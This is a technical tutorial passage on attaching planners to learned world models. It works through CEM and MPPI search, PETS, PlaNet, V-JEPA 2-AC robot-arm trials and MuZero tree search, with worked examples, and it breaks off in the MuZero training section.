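# Attaching search-based planners to learned world models

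## What does a world model lack that an agent has?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop. Engineers build one by training a neural network on recordings of some part of the world, such as kitchen videos, robot logs or frames from a game, until it can continue those recordings plausibly. An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. It may contain a world model, but the model alone does not choose actions. Conversion means turning an existing predictive model into the core of an agent.

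A cup sits on a table, with a camera above it and a robot arm beside it. A world model for this scene receives the last few camera images and predicts where the cup will be a moment later. Usually, an encoder network first compresses each image into a latent state, a vector of learned features that might capture the cup's position and speed but omit the grain of the wood. The model then predicts the next latent state rather than every pixel of the next image. Feeding each prediction back in as input yields the state after it. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps a planner looks ahead is its horizon.

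The world model doesn't specify where the cup should go. For that, the arm needs an objective, which is a score to maximize or minimize, such as the distance between the cup and a coaster, or a reward of 1 whenever the cup is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. A policy is a function that maps a state directly to an action, such as pushing right when the cup is left of the coaster. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state. It would be high for a cup at rest beside the coaster and low for a cup sliding towards the table's edge, although neither cup has earned any reward yet.

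Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview of learning by reward, gives the usual formula for that total. If r is the reward at each step, the return from time t is

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a particular policy, so the same cup position is worth more to a deft arm than to a clumsy one. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84, which gives the arm a mild reason to hurry.

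Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, requires a world model to capture how a robot and its surroundings change under the robot's actions, which excludes models that only generate plausible video. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in the Meta paper *Embodied AI Agents*, broaden the term to include planning actions. The broad definition without planning is the useful one for studying conversion, because it includes video generators that take no action input and separates the model from the component that chooses actions.

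### Predicting with and without an action

A passive world model estimates p(next state | past), the probability of each possible next state given what has happened so far. An action-conditioned world model also takes a proposed action as input and predicts its consequences by estimating p(next state | past, action).

Suppose the training videos show people at the table. In 80 per cent of them somebody nudges the cup and it stays on the table; in the other 20 per cent somebody shoves it and it falls. A well-trained passive model, given an image of the cup at rest, puts the chance of a fall at 20 per cent. As a forecast of the footage this is exactly right. For the robot arm it is useless, because the figure is 20 per cent whether the arm is about to nudge or to shove. The passive prediction is an average over whatever actions people tended to take:

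p(next state | past) = Σ p(action | past) × p(next state | past, action)

with the sum running over all the actions. To compare a nudge with a shove, a planner needs the separate terms on the right, and the passive model outputs only their total. An action-conditioned model would put the chance of a fall near zero for the nudge and near one for the shove. (A passive model's forecast does shift once the video shows the arm swinging fast, but by then somebody has already made the choice.) *World Models* (2026), another survey, makes action-conditioning one of the properties that separate a world model from a generic predictor, and illustrates it with the question "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?"

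An action input can still mislead if the recorded actions came from someone who knew more than the model does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, gives an example with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the correct box every time. A model trained on these records, without the prize's location, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it has to pick at random, but it then predicts the prize with probability 1 instead of the correct 1/2.

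The mistake lies in treating the model's own choice as evidence. When the expert opened box 1, that was a good reason to believe the prize was in box 1; when the model opens box 1 at random, it is no reason at all. The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, written do(action), which leaves beliefs about the hidden location where they were:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = Σ P(prize | location, open box 1) × P(location) = 1/2

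This calculation requires knowing what causes what, which we cannot always learn from records alone. The problem does not arise when the model's input includes everything the expert could see. Recordings of random actions also avoid it, because a random choice carries no information about the hidden box. A log of skilled human behaviour therefore calls for more care than a log of a robot acting at random, even though it looks like the ideal training material for an agent.

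### The four missing parts

To become an agent, a passive predictor needs an action input, an objective, a method of choosing actions, and a loop that acts and observes again.

An accurate action-conditioned model can predict equally well which actions will put a cup on a coaster and which will put it on the floor, but it does not rank either outcome above the other. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026), a paper on robot control, states that accurate prediction alone does not determine whether a future state serves the goal. The objective has to come from outside the prediction task. A person can write it by hand, supply a picture of the desired result, or train another network to estimate it.

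With an objective in hand, choosing between one nudge and one shove is trivial. Choosing a sequence is another matter. An arm that can push in any of 20 directions, ten times in a row, has about ten trillion sequences to consider, far too many to roll out one by one. A planner is a procedure that compares possible actions by their predicted consequences and picks one, and most of the craft lies in looking at only a tiny share of them. Three ways of choosing dominate the field:

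- Model-predictive control plans a short action sequence, executes its first part, observes the result and plans again, as V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's model for robot arms, does.
- Tree search grows a tree of possible action sequences and spends most of its effort on the promising branches, which is how DeepMind's MuZero plays board games.
- Imagination training uses rollouts of the model in place of real experience to train a policy, which then acts without any search; Dreamer is the best-known family of such agents.

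Murphy classifies model-predictive control and tree search as "decision-time planning", because they do their computing at each step, and Dreamer as "background planning", because it does its computing beforehand. Engineers can also train a policy without an explicit world model, by imitation or by trial and error in the real environment. Zhu adds that a good policy trained this way will often still have learned some of the environment's dynamics.

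An agent also acts in a loop. In Zhu's notation, it holds a history of everything it has observed and done, h(t) = (o(0), a(0), …, a(t−1), o(t)). It picks an action a(t), the world changes, and a new observation o(t+1) arrives. The agent adds both to its history before picking again. An arm without this loop would carry out a ten-push plan without checking the result of each push. If the cup caught on a damp patch at the second push, the remaining eight would be aimed at where the cup was supposed to be. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) makes the same distinction among video world models. Passive ones have no action input, "action" ones follow a fixed control sequence, and interactive ones close the loop. A video model that responds faithfully to a scripted list of steering commands therefore has an action input but still lacks the loop that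 an agent has.

### An early system with all the parts

The current use of the term "world model" goes back largely to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which presents its system as a simplified version of ideas from Schmidhuber's papers of 1990 to 2015 and traces related work to the 1980s. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) traces the idea further back, to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943 and to the engineers who have used models of a machine's behaviour to control it since the 1950s.

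Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has three components. A vision network compresses each video-game frame into a latent state z, which is a vector of 32 numbers in their car-racing task. A memory network keeps a running summary h of what has happened so far and estimates P(next z | action, z, h), so it is an action-conditioned world model in latent space. The controller is a very simple policy that multiplies z and h by a table of weights and adds a constant to get the steering, throttle and brake.

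For car racing, the vision and memory networks were trained on 10,000 recorded runs of a car driving at random. These two networks have about 4.8 million parameters between them and never received the game's score. Only the controller, which has 867 parameters, was trained using the score. An evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings of the weights and shifts towards those that score well, tuned the controller's weights in the real game. The finished agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where an average of 900 counts as solving the task. Without the memory network's summary h, it averaged 632 and wobbled off the track on sharper corners.

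The controller, which turned predictions into driving, had less than a five-thousandth as many parameters as the world model. This ratio is a weak measure of effort, though, because the controller still had to practise in the real game, and the game's designers had supplied the objective. The controller also never looked ahead with rollouts, and used the world model only as a source of good features.

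In the second experiment, the player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible in a scenario from the shooter game *Doom*. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's rollouts, which they called a dream. Predicting the next latent state was no longer enough, because the objective was survival time and latent states were not labeled for death. They therefore also trained the network to predict whether the player dies in the next frame. When moved to the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counts as success, but results varied very widely between runs. Both games were simple enough that random play supplied adequate training data. For harder games, they wrote, the agent would have to collect new experience repeatedly as its skill improved.

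### Why the size of the gap matters

Two prominent proposals for the future of AI start from world models and go in opposite directions. One, from LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, puts a world model at the centre of a goal-seeking agent. His design has six modules, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also describes. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them. Part of the cost is fixed by design and represents basic drives such as avoiding damage, while another part, the critic, learns to predict future cost and so acts as a value function. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

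The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, outputs its first action or first few, and the cycle repeats. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost and adjust the action accordingly. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) likens the cycle to model-predictive control, with the key difference that the world model is learned. The design includes all four missing parts, but the position paper that proposed it left a good deal open. Meta AI listed how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the unsolved questions.

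One of the four parts already seems to take little extra work where a strong video model exists. *Most of the Way There* (2026) reports that such models need "surprisingly little specialized adaptation" to predict the results of a real robot's actions, provided the training includes the physical actions. Further training on video alone was not enough.

A small gap between a world model and an agent would help LeCun's plan but would be a problem for Scientist AI, the powerful predictor without goals that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer product than an agent. They acknowledge that somebody could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continually feeding back what follows from each action. To prevent this, they would rely on technical guardrails, security around the system's use, and the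 law.

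## How does model-predictive control choose actions with a learned model?

Model-predictive control (MPC) adds a search on top of an unmodified action-conditioned world model. Engineers traditionally wrote this model by hand as equations of motion. When a learned model replaces those equations, the rest of the method hardly changes.

### The planning loop

An arm that has to put a cup on a coaster would repeat four steps:

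1. Encode the newest camera image as a latent state.
2. Search for the sequence of H actions with the best predicted outcome, where H is the horizon.
3. Execute the first action, or the first few.
4. Take a new image and return to step 1.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the second step compactly for a small world model that learns from pixels. If enc is the encoder, pred the world model and ẑ a predicted latent state, the rollout is

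ẑ(1) = enc(current image), ẑ(t+1) = pred(ẑ(t), a(t))

and the planner looks for the actions that minimize

C = ‖ẑ(H) − enc(goal image)‖²

This is the squared distance between the rollout's final latent state and the latent state of a picture of the desired result. The search varies only the actions while the model's weights stay fixed.

In a long rollout, the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, so errors build up and the end of a plan is less reliable than its beginning. Model-predictive control limits the effect of these errors by executing only the first few actions, then observing the new state and replanning. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) reports results for a common planner that carried out each plan to the end without replanning on Push-T, a task in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Success fell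 from 61.4 per cent at the shortest of five horizons to 2.8 per cent at the longest. Prediction error is probably not the only cause, because longer plans are also harder to find.

Many implementations exploit the close similarity between consecutive planning problems. *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes the usual method, a warm start, which shifts the previous plan forward by one step and begins the new search there.

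### One round of the cross-entropy method by hand

The simplest search is random shooting: draw many action sequences at random, roll each one out in the model, and take the best. It makes no use of what the poor sequences reveal about where to look next. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws its samples in batches and uses each batch to aim the next. The pseudo-code in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) has this form:

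1. Give every action in the sequence a bell curve to draw from, for example with mean 0 and spread 1.
2. Draw N action sequences.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
5. Replace the old means and spreads with those of the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and return the final mean as the plan.

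Suppose the cup can only slide along a line. It stands at position 0 and should get to position 3. The model predicts that a push of size a moves it from x to x + a. With a horizon of two pushes, the predicted end position is the sum of the pushes, and the cost is its distance from 3. Eight draws from bell curves with mean 0 and spread 1 might come out like this:

| Sequence | First push | Second push | Predicted end | Cost |
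|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 4.0 |

With K = 2, the elites are sequences 4 and 2. The new means are

first push: (0.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.0
second push: (1.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.1

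and the new spreads, as standard deviations, are

first push: √((0.2² + 0.2²) / 2) = 0.2
second push: √((0.5² + 0.5²) / 2) = 0.5

The averaged plan ends at 2.1, which is worse than the 2.4 of the best single sample, but the next batch is more likely to get close to the goal. A random sequence in the first round had about a 3 per cent chance of ending within half a unit of the goal, while one drawn from the new bell curves has about a 22 per cent chance. After a few more rounds, the samples cluster around plans that end near 3.

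Two elites are too few in practice. If both had happened to start with a push of 1.0, the spread of the first push would have dropped to zero, and every later sample would have started with that same push, even if it was a bad one. Real planners therefore keep ten or a hundred elites out of many hundreds of samples.

Suppose the search chooses pushes of 1.3 and 1.7, but a damp patch stops the cup at 0.9 on the first push. The planner discards the second push and searches again from 0.9, with 2.1 still to go. The model still doesn't account for the damp patch, so it will make the same error again, but each error wastes only part of one push.

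### Weighted averages and gradients

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples sequences around a current plan, but it keeps all of them and takes a weighted average. One of the original papers, *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017), applied it to autonomous driving. In the notation of *Sampling at Scale* (2026), a sequence k with cost J(k) gets the weight

w(k) = exp(−α·J(k)) / Σ exp(−α·J(r))

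where the sum runs over all samples and a larger α favours the cheapest sequences more strongly. With α = 1, sequence 4 in the table above gets 45 per cent of the weight and sequence 2 gets 25 per cent, while the other six share the rest. The new plan is then 0.77 followed by 0.94. This update moves the mean and leaves the spread where the engineers set it. Like CEM, MPPI needs no derivatives of the model or the cost, as *ProxPI* (2026) points out, so it works even with a simulator that the planner can only run forwards. The 2017 driving controller also drew a small share of its samples around zero instead of around the old plan, which let it recover when a disturbance had made the old plan useless.

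Because a neural world model has derivatives, a planner can also optimize actions by gradient descent, without sampling. It computes how the cost would change with each action and adjusts all the actions a little in the direction that lowers it. In the cup example with a squared cost, (a(1) + a(2) − 3)², the slope at the starting plan of two zero pushes is −6 for each push. A step size of 0.1 therefore raises both pushes to 0.6, the next step raises both to 0.96, and they approach 1.5 each. However, descent can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even when a very different plan would be far better. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) combines gradient descent with CEM by taking a few gradient steps on every sampled plan in each CEM round.

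No search method is best in every case. iCEM, an extended version of CEM, reuses some elites in the next batch and, as *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) describes it, makes consecutive random actions resemble one another. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), an adaptation of CEM that carried over 30 per cent of the elites raised full successes from 62 to 71 in 96 trials with one world model and from 68 to 78 with another. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) allowed each planner 9,000 model evaluations per decision and found that iCEM and MPPI did worse than CEM on most tasks. The same experiments suggest that the choice of actions to search over can matter more than the search method. When the planners searched over short learned skills instead of raw actions, a method that only picked the best of its first samples was the best or close to the best on three of the four tasks at the longest distance.

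### PETS and PlaNet

Two systems from 2018 made MPC with neural world models competitive with agents that learn by trial and error alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) presented PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"). Earlier work had combined a single neural network with random shooting. PETS used an ensemble of five networks and replaced random shooting with CEM, which sped up learning.

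Each of the five networks in PETS trains on its own resampling of the recorded data and outputs a probability distribution over the next state. The distribution captures randomness in the world, while disagreement between the networks indicates that there is too little data to determine what would happen. To score an action sequence, PETS runs 20 rollouts through the ensemble and averages their rewards, so a sequence gets a mediocre score if one network predicts high rewards and the other four predict mediocre ones.

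PETS starts with one trial of random actions, trains the ensemble on the results, plans with it for a whole trial, adds the new data and trains again. On four simulated control tasks, it matched the final performance of PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, in fewer than 100 trials. On one of them, a two-legged running robot called half-cheetah, PPO needed 125 times as much experience as PETS, and the more data-efficient Soft Actor-Critic needed eight times as much. Most of the advantage came from the model's handling of uncertainty. When Chua and colleagues removed both the ensemble and the probability distributions, the remaining plain network performed worst of all the variants. However, PETS had an easier task than a robot that has to work from camera images, because it planned over a compact description of the robot's state and could evaluate the reward function directly.

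A few months later, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced PlaNet, which works without either of these advantages, in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. Its only observations are 64-by-64-pixel camera images. Alongside the encoder and the world model, PlaNet trains a reward model that estimates the reward from the latent state. The planner therefore never has to generate an image, which makes it feasible to evaluate thousands of action sequences per decision. The latent state has a deterministic part, which carries information over many steps, and a random part, which allows for several possible futures. Without the random part, the agent did not learn at all.

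At each decision, PlaNet runs ten rounds of CEM. Each round samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and keeps the best 100, and PlaNet then executes the first action of the final mean. It has no policy network or value function. The agent repeats each chosen action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task, so 12 actions cover between 24 and 96 steps. Each search starts again from mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hafner and colleagues chose this over a warm start from the previous plan so that the planner wouldn't get stuck near that plan.

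They compared PlaNet on six tasks with D4PG, a strong trial-and-error method that also learns from images. They also ran the same CEM planner on the true simulator, as an estimate of what it could do with a perfect model. The scores have a maximum of 1,000:

| Task | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | CEM with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 862 | 821 | 850 |
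| Reach a target | 967 | 832 | 964 |
| Run (cheetah) | 524 | 662 | 656 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 985 | 700 | 825 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 980 | 930 | 993 |
| Walk | 968 | 951 | 994 |

PlaNet came close to D4PG on most tasks and beat it on running, with a hundredth of the experience. Prediction errors lowered its score by 125 points on the finger task and by almost nothing on running. Improving the model would not be enough to match D4PG on the finger task, where the planner scored 160 points lower even with the true simulator. The planner adds up rewards over only 12 actions and ignores anything later, so Hafner and colleagues suggest learning a value function to estimate the later rewards.

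On the running task with the true simulator, a horizon of about 8 worked best. A horizon of 6 was too short, and much longer horizons gave worse results because the search space grew faster than the planner could cover it. More samples and more rounds tended to help. CEM, which refines its plan, beat picking the best of 1,000 random sequences on all six tasks.

PlaNet had to collect its own data to reach these scores, much as Ha and Schmidhuber had expected for harder games. It failed on the cart, finger and walking tasks when it was trained only on recordings of random actions. Collecting new data is practical in a simulator, but a real arm that learned its world model this way would need weeks of trial and error, which V-JEPA 2-AC was an attempt to avoid.

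### V-JEPA 2-AC: from internet video to a robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a robot's world model mostly on video that contains no robot. Their first stage produced V-JEPA 2, a passive model. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", LeCun's design for predicting latent features instead of pixels. During training, the model predicts the features of hidden patches of a video. Because it doesn't predict pixels, it doesn't have to predict the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The training set held more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, and the largest encoder has about a billion parameters.

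For the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on top of it. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore gets its way of describing scenes from internet video, but it learned the effects of a robot's actions entirely from under 62 hours of short clips from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka arm by remote control. The clips had no rewards, task descriptions or success labels, and they included failed attempts.

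Each clip lasts four seconds and supplies 16 frames. The encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of patches with 1,408 features each, or about 360,000 numbers per frame. Droid also records the state of the robot's hand at every frame as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The team defined an action as the change in these seven numbers from one frame to the next, so nobody had to label the actions.

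If z(k) is the grid of features at frame k, s(k) the state of the hand, a(k) the action and P the predictor, the one-step loss is

L₁ = (1/15) Σ ‖P(actions, hand states and features up to frame k) − z(k+1)‖₁

with k running from 1 to 15. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between all the features. In this loss every prediction starts from the true features of the earlier frames. During planning the predictor may have to build on its own output, so the team added a two-step loss:

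L₂ = ‖P(a(1), a(2); s(1), z(1)) − z(3)‖₁

Here the predictor receives only the first frame and must use its own prediction of frame 2 to predict frame 3. Training minimizes L₁ + L₂ and updates only the predictor.

Planning needs no further training. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the frozen encoder turns it into goal features z(goal). The objective is to make the L1 distance between predicted and desired features as small as possible:

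E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z(goal)‖₁

The search uses the CEM procedure from the cup example, but each action has seven numbers instead of one. For each decision, the planner runs ten rounds, drawing 800 candidate actions in each and keeping the best 10. The arm completes the chosen movement before the planner starts a new search from the next image.

Replanning after each step can compensate for large errors in a plan. For a reaching task in which the correct movement was 10 cm in one direction, Assran and colleagues plotted the objective over a range of movements. Its minimum lay at about 5 cm in the same direction. Without replanning, the arm would have stopped about halfway to its target, but an arm that moves in the right direction and covers half the remaining distance at each step still gets there. In three reaching tests, the hand came within 4 cm of its target, and the distance shrank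 with every step.

### The robot trials

The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in Droid. Both arms used the same weights, a single low-resolution camera and no data from the site. For comparison, the team ran Octo, a policy that had learned by imitation from over a million robot trajectories, and trained it further on all of Droid with goal images. Each method had ten trials per task in each laboratory:

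| Task | Octo, lab 1 / lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 / lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 20% / 10% | 70% / 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% / 0% | 30% / 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 20% / 10% | 90% / 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% / 70% | 80% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 20% / 10% | 80% / 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% / 10% | 80% / 50% |

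These percentages are rough because there were few trials. For grasping the cup, 13 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 41 and 85 per cent, and Octo's 3 in 20 with a rate between 3 and 38 per cent, so the advantage there is real. For moving while holding a box, 15 successes against 14 is not a detectable difference. Attempts with the cup and the box also failed in different ways. The gripper had to put one finger inside the cup and close on its rim, which a slightly misplaced hand would miss, whereas for the box it had to open its fingers wide enough.

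V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but grasped it in only 5 of 20 when that was the whole task. The extra images provided for the pick-and-place task may have helped.

Octo was a weak baseline. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) later tested several robot policies on similar pick-and-place tasks. Octo never succeeded from a single goal image, while π0.5-DROID, a stronger policy that takes instructions in words, succeeded in 68 per cent of trials with a cup and 36 per cent with a box. The comparison with Octo therefore suggests that planning in a model with 62 hours of robot data can outperform an imitation policy with far more, but it does not establish that planning beats imitation in general. The choice of world model also mattered, since the same kind of search over the video generator Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task.

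### The help that the planner needed

The pick-and-place results depend on three photographs that a person prepared: one of the hand gripping the object, one of the object near its destination, and one of the object in place. The planner used the first as its goal for four steps, then switched automatically to the second for ten steps and to the third for the last four.

These sub-goals compensated for a planning horizon of one step. A planner that looks one movement ahead chooses the movement that immediately makes the scene look most like the goal picture. This greedy approach suits reaching and grasping. But to move a cup, the hand may first have to move away from its position in the final picture, which makes the match worse before it gets better. Assran and colleagues found that longer horizons also worked reasonably well on their tasks but took more computing time. They acknowledge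 that pick-and-place without sub-goals would require planning further ahead, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* tested this by retraining the V-JEPA 2-AC design on about 130 hours of robot data and giving the planner only the final image, without the intermediate ones. The planner never completed a pick-and-place in 50 trials with a cup and 50 with a box. It succeeded in 30 per cent of drawer trials, and every success was on a task that a straight push or pull could solve.

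The team then added a second world model that predicts in longer steps, covering up to four seconds. Its inputs are macro-actions, each of which summarises a series of small movements in four numbers. CEM first searches over macro-actions for a route to the final picture. The first latent state on that route becomes the sub-goal for the original planner, and both levels plan again after every step. Success rose to 70 per cent with the cup, 60 per cent with the box and 70 per cent on drawers. The low-level model and its data were unchanged, so the improvement came from the planning. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth. A learned model can thus supply the sub-goals that a person previously prepared, but this requires training a second predictor.

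The same hierarchy helped in simulation. On Push-T, planning with DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder, succeeded in 84 per cent of trials when the start and goal were 25 steps apart and in 17 per cent when they were 75 steps apart. Adding a second level raised these rates to 89 and 61 per cent.

V-JEPA 2-AC also needed a well-placed camera. Its actions are movements along the robot's own axes, but the model isn't given the camera's position, so it has to infer the direction of those axes from the image. The robot's base is often out of view, and then the image isn't enough to determine the direction. The team tried camera positions by hand until one worked, and used it for all the experiments.

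To measure the problem, the team moved the camera around the table, recorded about 200 random movements at each position, and compared each real movement with the one that the model inferred from the images before and after. The inferred directions were rotated relative to the true ones, by an angle almost proportional to how far the camera had moved. Averaged over all positions, the error was about 1.6 cm on movements of about 5 cm. Because the error is so regular, a robot could easily correct it by making some random movements on arrival, estimating the rotation and undoing it in every later action. The team proposed this calibration but did not use it in the trials. Training on more varied views did not solve the problem, because adding Droid's right-hand cameras to the left-hand ones made the model worse unless it also received the camera's position.

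The team also limited each action to a displacement of roughly 13 cm, because larger movements are rare in the training data and the model's predictions for them are unreliable. The limit restricts the search to movements the model can predict more reliably, but it slows the arm down.

Later experiments suggest further weaknesses. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) tested a planner based on the successor model V-JEPA 2.1 on a simulated arm, given only a picture of the goal. It succeeded in 35.2 per cent of trials overall and in none of those that required placing an object. A different predictor, with the same features and the same goal distance, raised the overall rate to 58.3 per cent, and a model that represents each object separately reached 86.1 per cent. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), a real arm with the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder completed 60 of 100 trials by minimizing the distance to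 the goal features, and 85 with a model trained to supply a learned score instead. In both cases the model had first trained on 200 recordings from that arm. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports that success on a real Franka arm rose as the world model grew from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, but for each task a person still had to set the object in position and photograph the goal.

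## How does tree search work when the rules are learned?

The planners described so far sample whole action sequences and score each one. This suits a robot arm sliding a cup, because similar plans have similar results. In chess, changing one move can turn a winning plan into a losing one, and an opponent chooses every second move. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) therefore builds its plans one action at a time, as branches of a tree. Plans that open with the same moves share a branch, so a bad result late in one plan lowers the estimate for those shared moves.

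DeepMind's AlphaZero used this search to reach superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but its programmers had to supply the rules so that the search could work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules inside the search with a learned model.

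### Three functions and a tree

MuZero consists of three neural networks:

s(0) = h(observations so far)
r(k), s(k) = g(s(k−1), a(k))
p(k), v(k) = f(s(k))

The representation function h encodes the recent frames or board positions into a latent state. The dynamics function g is a world model that predicts the reward and the next latent state from the current latent state and an action. The prediction function f takes a latent state and estimates its value v and a policy p, which gives a probability for each action.

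Each node of the search tree is a latent state, and the current situation is the root. For every action at a node, the tree stores a prior P (the probability from the policy), a visit count N(a) and a mean value Q. The search consists of many simulations, each of which has three stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the root, take the action with the highest score at each node until the path leaves the tree.
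2. *Expansion.* Run g once to predict the reward and the new latent state, run f once on that state, and add it to the tree.
3. *Backup.* Return along the path, add one to each visit count and update each mean value.

The score in the selection stage comes from the pUCT formula:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × (c₁ + log((N + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

Here N is the total number of visits to all actions at the node. The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second favours actions that the policy recommends and the search has rarely tried. DeepMind set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652, so the last factor hardly changes in practice, rising from 1.25 to only 1.29 after 800 visits.

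If the path is l actions long, the backup for the root action is

G = r(1) + γ·r(2) + … + γ^(l−1)·r(l) + γ^l·v(l)

which is the return from the first section with a value estimate in place of everything beyond the last step. The value function lets the search stop after a few actions without ignoring what comes later, as PlaNet's planner did. Since rewards can have any size, MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far.

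At the root, the real game supplies the list of legal moves. Deeper in the tree, MuZero relies on the policy, which soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can continue past the end of a game because training teaches the network to keep predicting the final result there. MuZero-style programs usually keep different orders of the same moves on separate branches, even though they may lead to the same position, which simplifies the bookkeeping, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

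### Four simulations by hand

Suppose the arm can push the cup left or right, and the policy gives these pushes priors of 0.7 and 0.3. The only reward is 1 for getting the cup onto the coaster, without discounting, so each value is an estimated chance of success. The values of the new states are made up:

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Push chosen | Value of new state | Left afterwards | Right afterwards |
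|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | 0.6 | No visits | 1 visit, mean 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | Left | 0.1 | 1 visit, mean 0.10 | 1 visit, mean 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.87 | Right | 0.9 | 1 visit, mean 0.10 | 2 visits, mean 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.97 | Right | 0.9 | 1 visit, mean 0.10 | 3 visits, mean 0.80 |

Before the first simulation there are no visits, so the square root is zero and both scores are zero. Here the tie goes to right. In the second simulation the scores are

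left: 0 + 0.7 × √1 / 1 × 1.25 = 0.88
right: 0.6 + 0.3 × √1 / 2 × 1.25 = 0.79

The search tries left because of its high prior, but the resulting state is poor. The third simulation goes right again. Because the state after this push is already in the tree, the search uses the same formula to choose the next push from there and adds a state two pushes ahead. The fourth simulation also starts with a push to the right and adds another state to that branch.

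MuZero then draws its real move with probabilities proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where T is a temperature. If pushing right has three visits and the other action has one, MuZero pushes right with probability 3/4 at T = 1, 9/10 at T = 0.5 and 81/82 at T = 0.25. In Atari games, DeepMind lowered the temperature through these three settings during training, so the agent explored more at first. Visit counts are more reliable than mean values, because one lucky estimate can give an action a high mean but not many visits. After the real move, MuZero observes the result and starts a new search, just as in model-predictive control.

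### How search results become training targets

In the example, the policy gave left a probability of 0.7, but the search gave it only a quarter of the visits. MuZero trains the policy to output the visit shares of 25 and 75 per cent directly. The next search from a similar state begins with better priors, so the same four simulations achieve more. Their visit counts become the next training target.

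The networks learn from stored games that the agent has played using this search. Training starts from a real observation at time t, runs the model forward with the actions that the agent really took, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened:

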